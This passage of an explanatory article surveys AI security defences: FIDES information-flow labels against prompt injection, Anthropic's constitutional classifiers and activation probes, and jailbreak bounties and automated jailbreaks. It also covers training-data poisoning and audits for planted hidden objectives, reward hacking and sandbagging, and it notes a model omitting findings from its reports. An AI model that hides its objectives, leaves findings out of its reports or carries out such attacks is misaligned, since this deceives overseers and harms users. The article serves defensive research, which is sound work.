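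The most serious of the limitations Microsoft lists for the release is that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A missing label, like an omission from SGLang's denylist, may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would prefer FIDES to treat unlabelled data as untrusted, in which case a missing label would show up as a blocked task.

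Restrictions also accumulate. After one untrusted report enters the conversation, everything the agent does for the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report. An agent that works for hours may therefore lose access to its most valuable tools early on. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages. Costa and colleagues describe another possible remedy, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues. It finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

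When FIDES blocks a call, it can ask the user to approve an exception. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, which can cause confirmation fatigue: people get so used to the requests that they approve them without reading. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much flow control reduces these requests. They ran agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals each agent needed across all the tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. The same agent needed about 32 with labels and checks, and FIDES needed about 19. The agent that always asked completed 24.3% of tasks with no human help, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

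The same researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and rules so it can account for them when planning. It completed 59.1% of tasks without help. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. For example, if an email lists ten jobs that each require a trusted conversation, an agent that reads it without an endorsement would need ten approvals. If the user endorses the email, Prudentia relabels it as trusted and does all ten jobs without asking again.

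Endorsement saves effort but makes that one decision more important. If the user overlooks an eleventh job hidden in the email, the agent can carry it out without another request. The researchers assumed that people would always reject an attacker's action, and they did not test real users. They suggest that requests should show where the data came from and what its labels are, so the user would at least know that a stranger wrote the text behind the request.

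### What the guarantee covers

FIDES guarantees that a tool call runs only if it satisfies its rule, however persuasive the attacker's text is. No training method or classifier can guarantee this. The guarantee depends on correct labels, rules that cover every dangerous tool, and enforcement software without flaws. It also assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy. If an attacker tricks the user into pasting a malicious message into the request, FIDES labels the message as trusted.

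Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. It means that if the agent takes the same steps, changing a secret cannot change anything the public can see. Formally, suppose two situations, d₁ and d₂, have the same public data but may have different secrets, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of steps by the agent. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public data.

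The property does not cover secrets that affect which steps the agent takes. Suppose an agent sends a supplier a standard public notice only when a confidential bank balance is above £10,000. The notice contains no secret text, so it may pass the check, but a supplier who knows about this condition can learn something about the balance from whether the notice arrives. A stricter property, non-interference, would prevent this, but the researchers rejected it because it would stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading a secret. Their proof also does not cover clues such as how long the agent takes.

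Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe how small leaks can add up in CaMeL, a defence similar to FIDES. CaMeL tracks labels inside the agent's program, but an ordinary loop outside the program restarts it after a failure. Whether a rule blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated runs can recover the whole secret bit by bit. They also argue that FIDES's deliberate exceptions, such as accepting a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, are hard to audit because a harmless exception looks the same as a leak on a given run.

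Their alternative is a small programming language for agents that requires the programmer to write each such exception explicitly. A proof checker has verified that the language tracks labels correctly, including when a model writes new code during the run. In AgentDojo's banking setting, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

FIDES also permits some harms by design, the clearest being false text. On AgentDojo, one attack tries to make the agent tell the user that a particular hotel is "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES does not block this, because no tool call breaks a rule and no secret leaks. The researchers did not count such cases as successful attacks, nor did they count a few actions that the rules allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. The result of zero therefore means only that no attack broke the rules.

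For the insurer, a hidden instruction in a letter could make the assistant's summary omit a deadline or say that the company has already paid a claim. An employee who believed the summary might then do the damage that FIDES stopped the agent from doing. The label can help if the application shows it, for instance by marking the summary as based on an outsider's letter. Flow control also doesn't prevent ordinary errors. A model that misreads a request in a trusted conversation can still send a confidential file to the wrong person, because the rules treat sending it as the user's choice.

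### Testing with attackers who know the rules

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks written before FIDES existed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the defences Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed tests, and that the evidence for FIDES and similar systems still comes mostly from such tests. FIDES is probably harder to defeat than a classifier, since rewording an attack does not change a label. An attacker who knows the system would instead look for a tool without a label, a harmful action that the rules permit or a user who approves everything, and a fixed set of attacks may not test any of these weaknesses.

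They carried out a small adaptive test of Progent, a different system that checks the name and details of each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes this list and can extend it during a task, so attackers can try to persuade the model to permit harmful actions. The researchers attempted this by disguising such actions as routine steps that somebody had already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran the test three times.

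| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak, and making the instruction sound routine may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks don't measure Progent's effect. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, though they call the result preliminary.

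The test is only indirect evidence about FIDES, because developers write the rules in FIDES and attackers have no rule-writing model to persuade. A comparable test would let skilled attackers study a real company's labels and tools for weeks, then try to cause harm by working within the rules or getting around them.

### What a record of labels and decisions can explain

The released version of FIDES records the labels and the decision for each tool call. In the GitHub example, an engineer could see from this record that the agent read an untrusted report, then read .env, and then tried to post a comment that the confidentiality rule blocked. The agent might not report any of this, because the attacker's note included an instruction not to. The EchoLeak email contained a similar instruction, so Copilot's answer gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it. The employee would have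 seen at most what looked like a broken image.

An attacker who fools a model can also distort its account of its actions, but the attacker's text cannot make the separate program that keeps the record leave anything out. A model can also omit things when nobody is attacking it. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated settings, Anthropic found two cases in which the model did not report something it had found. One involved a fictional note on how to steal a model's weights. Anthropic thinks these omissions were a side effect of its measures against prompt injection.

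The record can help narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose the insurer's assistant has sent a claim file to a stranger. If the conversation was trusted when the file went out, and the labels were correct, no outside letter could have caused the error. The engineers can then check whether the assistant misunderstood the employee or acted on a backdoor. If the conversation was untrusted, they can use the record to see which outside letters the assistant had read by then, which may leave three letters to examine instead of thousands.

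The record cannot show which of the three letters, if any, was responsible, because the untrusted label means only that outside text could have influenced the action. Engineers could rerun the task, removing a different letter each time, to see when the assistant stops sending the file. They could also read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, although it may not reveal the real cause. If a developer forgot to label the tool that fetches letters, the record would wrongly show the conversation as trusted, and the engineers would search for a backdoor while the malicious letter stayed in the store.

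## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a model and probes inside it

FIDES checks an agent's tool calls, but its basic design lets any text through to the user. It therefore doesn't stop a user who tries to get harmful text from the model, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Developers defend against these attempts, called jailbreaks, by training the model to refuse and by adding classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and harmful. Anthropic has published detailed results for one such set, Constitutional Classifiers.

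### Three ways to harden a model

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It works well on requests that resemble the training examples. A jailbreak can succeed by disguising a harmful request, for example with role-play or a cipher, so that it looks more like the requests the model learned to help with.

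In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct responses, and retrain the model. In a variant called latent adversarial training, they alter the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) instead of rewriting the prompt. With either method, the model learns most about the kinds of attack its developers thought to produce.

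A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so developers can retrain it in response to a new attack without changing the main model. They can also make it stricter on one dangerous subject without affecting how it treats other subjects. Because it produces only a score, a jailbreak can't make it write a forbidden answer, but unusual wording can still cause it to give harmful text a low score.

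In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared refusal training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from people trying to jailbreak Claude. A version of the model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, but adding a classifier on the input reduced it to 2%, and adding a second on the output reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the unprotected model because many testers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

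### From written rules to two filters

The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because one method works for every step.

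Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers in four stages:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of every kind on the list.
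3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks, so the classifiers received a form of adversarial training.
4. The researchers trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content, because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry, including homework questions.

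The output classifier scores the answer after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the platform stops the answer. This lets users read an answer as the model writes it, but the platform cannot take back words already shown, so the classifier has to detect harmful answers early.

### The first tests, in 2024 and 2025

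Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

Anthropic had tested an earlier prototype for two months by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to describe a success, but it resulted from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Careful coding therefore matters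 for the software around the filter as well as for the filter itself.

The prototype was also far too strict for general use, refusing about 44% of Claude's normal traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals came from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. A version that used the later method with the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. No system in the 2025 paper had both the prototype's record against human attackers and the 0.38-point increase in refusals.

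In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system that people could plausibly have used. The 339 participants it counted as serious spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but on the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas on a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

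### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, so an attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material that the input classifier would miss, or get the model to answer in coded language that the output classifier would pass as harmless.

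Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Because the loss varies between disguises, an attacker who keeps looking may find one that lowers accuracy less than either of these.

The researchers replaced the input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and passes about 10% to the stronger one, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

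In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. The model already computes these numbers to write its answer, so reusing them takes very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

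### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

- t is the position of a token in the exchange.
- a_t is the list of activations at that position. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model.
- w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products.
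- b is a learned constant that shifts the score up or down.
- σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text up to position t.

Suppose a model has only three activations, and a user asks "how to kill a Python process", an ordinary question about stopping a program. The activations at the word "kill" are (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (2, 1, 2) and b = −1. The score before applying σ is 4 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. A probe that used only the activations at this word would raise an alarm.

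The researchers avoid this by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens. If the six words score −4, −4, 3, −3, −5 and −5, the highest average over a window of three words is (−4 + 3 − 3)/3, or about −1.3, which σ turns into 0.21. A passage that scored 2, 3 and 3 would average 2.7 and give 0.94. Anthropic trained its probe with a window of 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

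The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore weight each position by e raised to its averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe then incurs little penalty for giving the opening a low score, but a heavy one for confidently flagging a harmless conversation.

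If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a stronger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers because the probe and the text classifier made less similar mistakes, which is what defence in depth requires.

### What the successor costs and how well it resisted

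The researchers had people attack each version and counted high-risk jailbreaks, which got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (older filters = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
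| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when the researchers ran their version of the older design on recent traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is closer to a third. The final system's rate comes from a month in which it scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking them.

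The evidence for greater resistance is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

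### False alarms in ten million requests

On a large platform, even a 0.05% refusal rate can block many harmless requests. The table shows what would happen with ten million requests if a filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of the harmless ones and caught 95% of attacks.

| Attacks among the requests | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | about 5,000 | 66% |
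| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

The filter is equally good in all three rows, but a smaller share of its alarms are real as attacks become rarer, because the number of harmless requests hardly changes. If r is the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests it blocks, the share of alarms that are real is rd/(rd + (1 − r)f). At f = 0.38%, the filter would block about 38,000 harmless requests, and in the last row only one alarm in 400 would be real.

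An operator who closed accounts after one alarm would therefore punish mostly innocent people. Waiting for several alarms helps, but less than one might expect, because some innocent users set off the filter repeatedly, such as a toxicologist whose work might trigger it every day.

A second stage allows the first check to be sensitive without blocking too many requests. Of every ten million requests, Anthropic's probe sends about 550,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, which refuses only about 5,000. Blocking all 550,000 would make the service unusable.

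An even higher false-positive rate is tolerable if an alarm doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. With a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Ten million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read, so each assessment includes a priority score that helps reviewers choose which conversations to read. Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other checks missed. A prompt that fools the model could also distort its assessment, so the method works best as an addition to separate classifiers.

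### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that simple probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

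The failure comes from averaging the token scores, because a few high scores barely change the average of a long prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, which would raise an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances for one token to score high by accident. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

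The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, but differently from Anthropic. Their probe classifies the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and passes only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything and produced slightly fewer errors, though the difference in errors is within the margin of uncertainty. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack because attacks are so rare.

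These methods did little against attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories, the preferred probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google uses probes for Gemini, but as one of several protections.

### An automated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute

Outside testers have also broken Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack. The attacking program's only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each attempt, and it uses this to improve its prompts over hundreds of thousands of attempts. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that were not used to develop them.

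The attack raised the average score on a set of dangerous biology questions from 0% to 25.5% against Anthropic's classifiers, and to 68% with additional prompting. It took 660,000 queries and about $330. The attack reached 75.6% against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, for about $210. UK AISI says the Anthropic system it attacked was the one from the 2025 public challenge, so the Anthropic result may not apply to the version with probes.

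The low price excludes months of research, and the institute says an expert at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with help. OpenAI had also exempted the testers' accounts from the bans that would probably have stopped an ordinary customer. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Hundreds of thousands of near-identical attempts are conspicuous even if the last one looks harmless. This monitoring requires someone to store the requests, which conflicts with the privacy some business customers pay for. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic began a public test of a system that looks for these patterns while the conversations stay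 in the customer's own cloud storage.

Outside testing of this kind usually depends on the developer's consent. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the institute did not get to test that model before its September 2026 release, the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute.

### The withdrawal and repair of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed them and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online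 after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

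Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a small jailbreak may unlock only those requests. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Getting a model to find a flaw that every scanner already detects would count as the lowest level.

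The margin also catches harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filter at launch. When that happens, a less capable model answers instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules in more detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Written rules made the repair easier because biologists could read and criticise them, which they could not have done with the classifier's weights.

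A classifier works only where it is turned on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which exchanges with Anthropic's contractors bypassed the biology classifiers. Jailbreak tests can't reveal such a gap, because they attack the filter where it is running. Operators can check every route to the model for gaps by sending a harmless test phrase that the filter should always block.

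### What a probe's score leaves unexplained

A probe flags an exchange when the model's activations resemble those that accompanied harmful exchanges in the probe's training data. That resemblance is not an explanation, although probes came out of interpretability research. In the main experiments, Cunningham and colleagues took the training labels from another classifier, so the probe learned to predict that classifier's labels from the activations.

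A high score could have several causes. For example, the model might be processing a request for a weapon, or only a lot of technical vocabulary that often appears in such requests. The second possibility is a real concern because the researchers' probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. The weights w aren't enough to identify the cause, because they show which activations the probe relies on, and the model may use those activations differently when it writes its answer. To test whether the activations affect the answer, researchers would have to change them and see whether the answer changes as expected.

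Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate activations than to disguise text. This is plausible, and the combined system's results give it some support, but the stories that Google's probe missed show that rewording a request can change the activations enough to hide it.

A probe also detects only the property its developers trained it to detect. One trained on chemical weapons would probably give a low score to a coding model that was planting a vulnerability. To train a probe for that, developers would need examples of the behaviour, so they would already have to know what to look for.

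## The hidden-objective audit: searching a model for a planted goal

People who audit a whole model have a harder task than developers who train a probe, because they may not know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. If a coding model has a backdoor that responds only to a certain company's name, and one request in 100,000 mentions that company, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of never triggering the backdoor. An attacker can also choose a trigger that nobody types by accident. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. A valid signature on the weights doesn't rule out a backdoor either.

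### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker poisoning a model's training data through public web pages had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and few attackers could get that many into the data unnoticed.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption was wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500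 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured this with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, but they worked about equally well in both.

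The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage for a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples), where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and a filter could readily spot random tokens in a web page. A backdoor that writes subtly flawed code might need many more documents, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Still, developers can no longer assume that a large training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned documents. A larger set may help the attacker, since it draws on more pages where 250 documents could be planted.

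Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

### Training data that looks harmless

Developers also screen training data for harmful content, often with another model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers asked Claude to write data that would pass such a screen and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outside attacker would rarely get so much practice against a company's own screen, and Anthropic has other defences. But this was an adaptive attack, and defences against prompt injection have often failed that kind of test.

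A screen can also miss poison because it checks the data in pieces. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

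The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so either could be the cue for German. Training tends to link the German to the task, and the model then uses none in ordinary conversation. Once the training data also includes number lists with neither the name nor any German, only the name can explain the difference.

This experiment needs a teacher and student that start as the same model, but Clarke and colleagues found similar effects without a teacher. The effect on bad behaviour was smaller. In one test, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the unusual instructions that had accompanied the poisoned data in training.

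Clean text does not always strengthen a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of clean text hardly mattered. Clean examples strengthened the backdoor most when they closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger. A company that buys similar data from two suppliers could therefore test each batch separately, find nothing, and still create a backdoor by combining them. To detect it, the company would need to train a model on the combined data and test it with inputs that include the trigger.

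### Four teams and one hidden objective

If the data can pass inspection, auditors have to examine the finished model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether this works by giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a later study that builds on the experiment.

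The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score from whatever grades the model instead of doing the job well. For instance, a model that has learned that long answers score well might pad everything it writes. The researchers planted the objective by training the model on documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the objective, so asking it directly was unlikely to work.

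Two of the techniques from this audit get around such training by having the model write something other than the assistant's replies. A chat model is trained to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but it can also predict the user's side. An auditor can have it write a user message, which may reveal what kinds of conversation it was trained on. The auditor can also remove the chat format and have the model continue plain text. Training that taught the assistant to keep a secret may not carry over to either situation.

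The result is encouraging, but real auditors will usually have a harder task. The successful teams could search the model's weights and training data, while a company that rents a model over the internet usually sees neither. The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor who doesn't know this can't easily tell when to stop, and may find nothing only because the search was too short. Finally, researchers had planted the objective deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a problem that emerged gradually from ordinary training may be harder to find.

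They also cite a less successful exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

### From activations to features

Auditors with access to the weights can examine the model's activations. But a single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models combine activations to represent far more concepts than they have activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these combinations into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

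Take a model with three activations that represents four concepts, each as a pattern:

| Concept | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Regulation | d₁ = (1, 1, 1) |
| Criticism | d₂ = (1, −1, −1) |
| Cookery | d₃ = (−1, 1, −1) |
| Football | d₄ = (−1, −1, 1) |

The first activation is positive for both regulation and criticism, so nobody could tell from that number alone which of them the text is about. The autoencoder compares the whole list of activations, a, with each pattern to get the strength of each feature. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

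fᵢ = max(0, dᵢ · a / 3)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + f₄d₄

If the activations are (2, 2, 2), the strength of "regulation" is (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2. For "criticism" the result is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, which is negative, so the strength is 0. The other two strengths are also 0. The rebuilt activations are 2 × (1, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 2), which match the originals exactly.

In practice nobody knows the patterns beforehand. The autoencoder starts with random ones and adjusts them, over a huge number of examples, to make this quantity small:

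L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the strengths (3, 1, 1, 1) would be as good as (2, 0, 0, 0), because both rebuild (2, 2, 2). The penalty is 6λ for (3, 1, 1, 1) and 2λ for (2, 0, 0, 0), so training favours the explanation with a single active feature. "Sparse" refers to this preference for few active features.

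The method can lose information. If a text criticises a regulation and both concepts have a strength of 3, the activations are (6, 0, 0). The autoencoder in this example finds the right two features but gives each a strength of 2, so it rebuilds only (4, 0, 0). When many features are active at once, an auditor can't be sure that the missing part is unimportant.

Someone also has to name the features, usually by having another model read the passages that activate each one most strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the results disappointed researchers. A feature they had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection, and different teams got different features from the same model. Biologists can more easily check their labels. According to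 IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs*, some features that MIT researchers extracted from a protein model matched known protein families.

### Reading the model's insides compared with asking it questions

An audit by human teams is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people, and 56 models instead of one. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from sample conversations. Within each pair, one received weaker training against confessing and the other received stronger training, which also penalised confessions the model had made earlier.

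The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The table gives the overall results for some of the 13 set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
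| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools question the model in unusual ways but do not look inside it. They also depended on the helper to write their prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often didn't use the tools.

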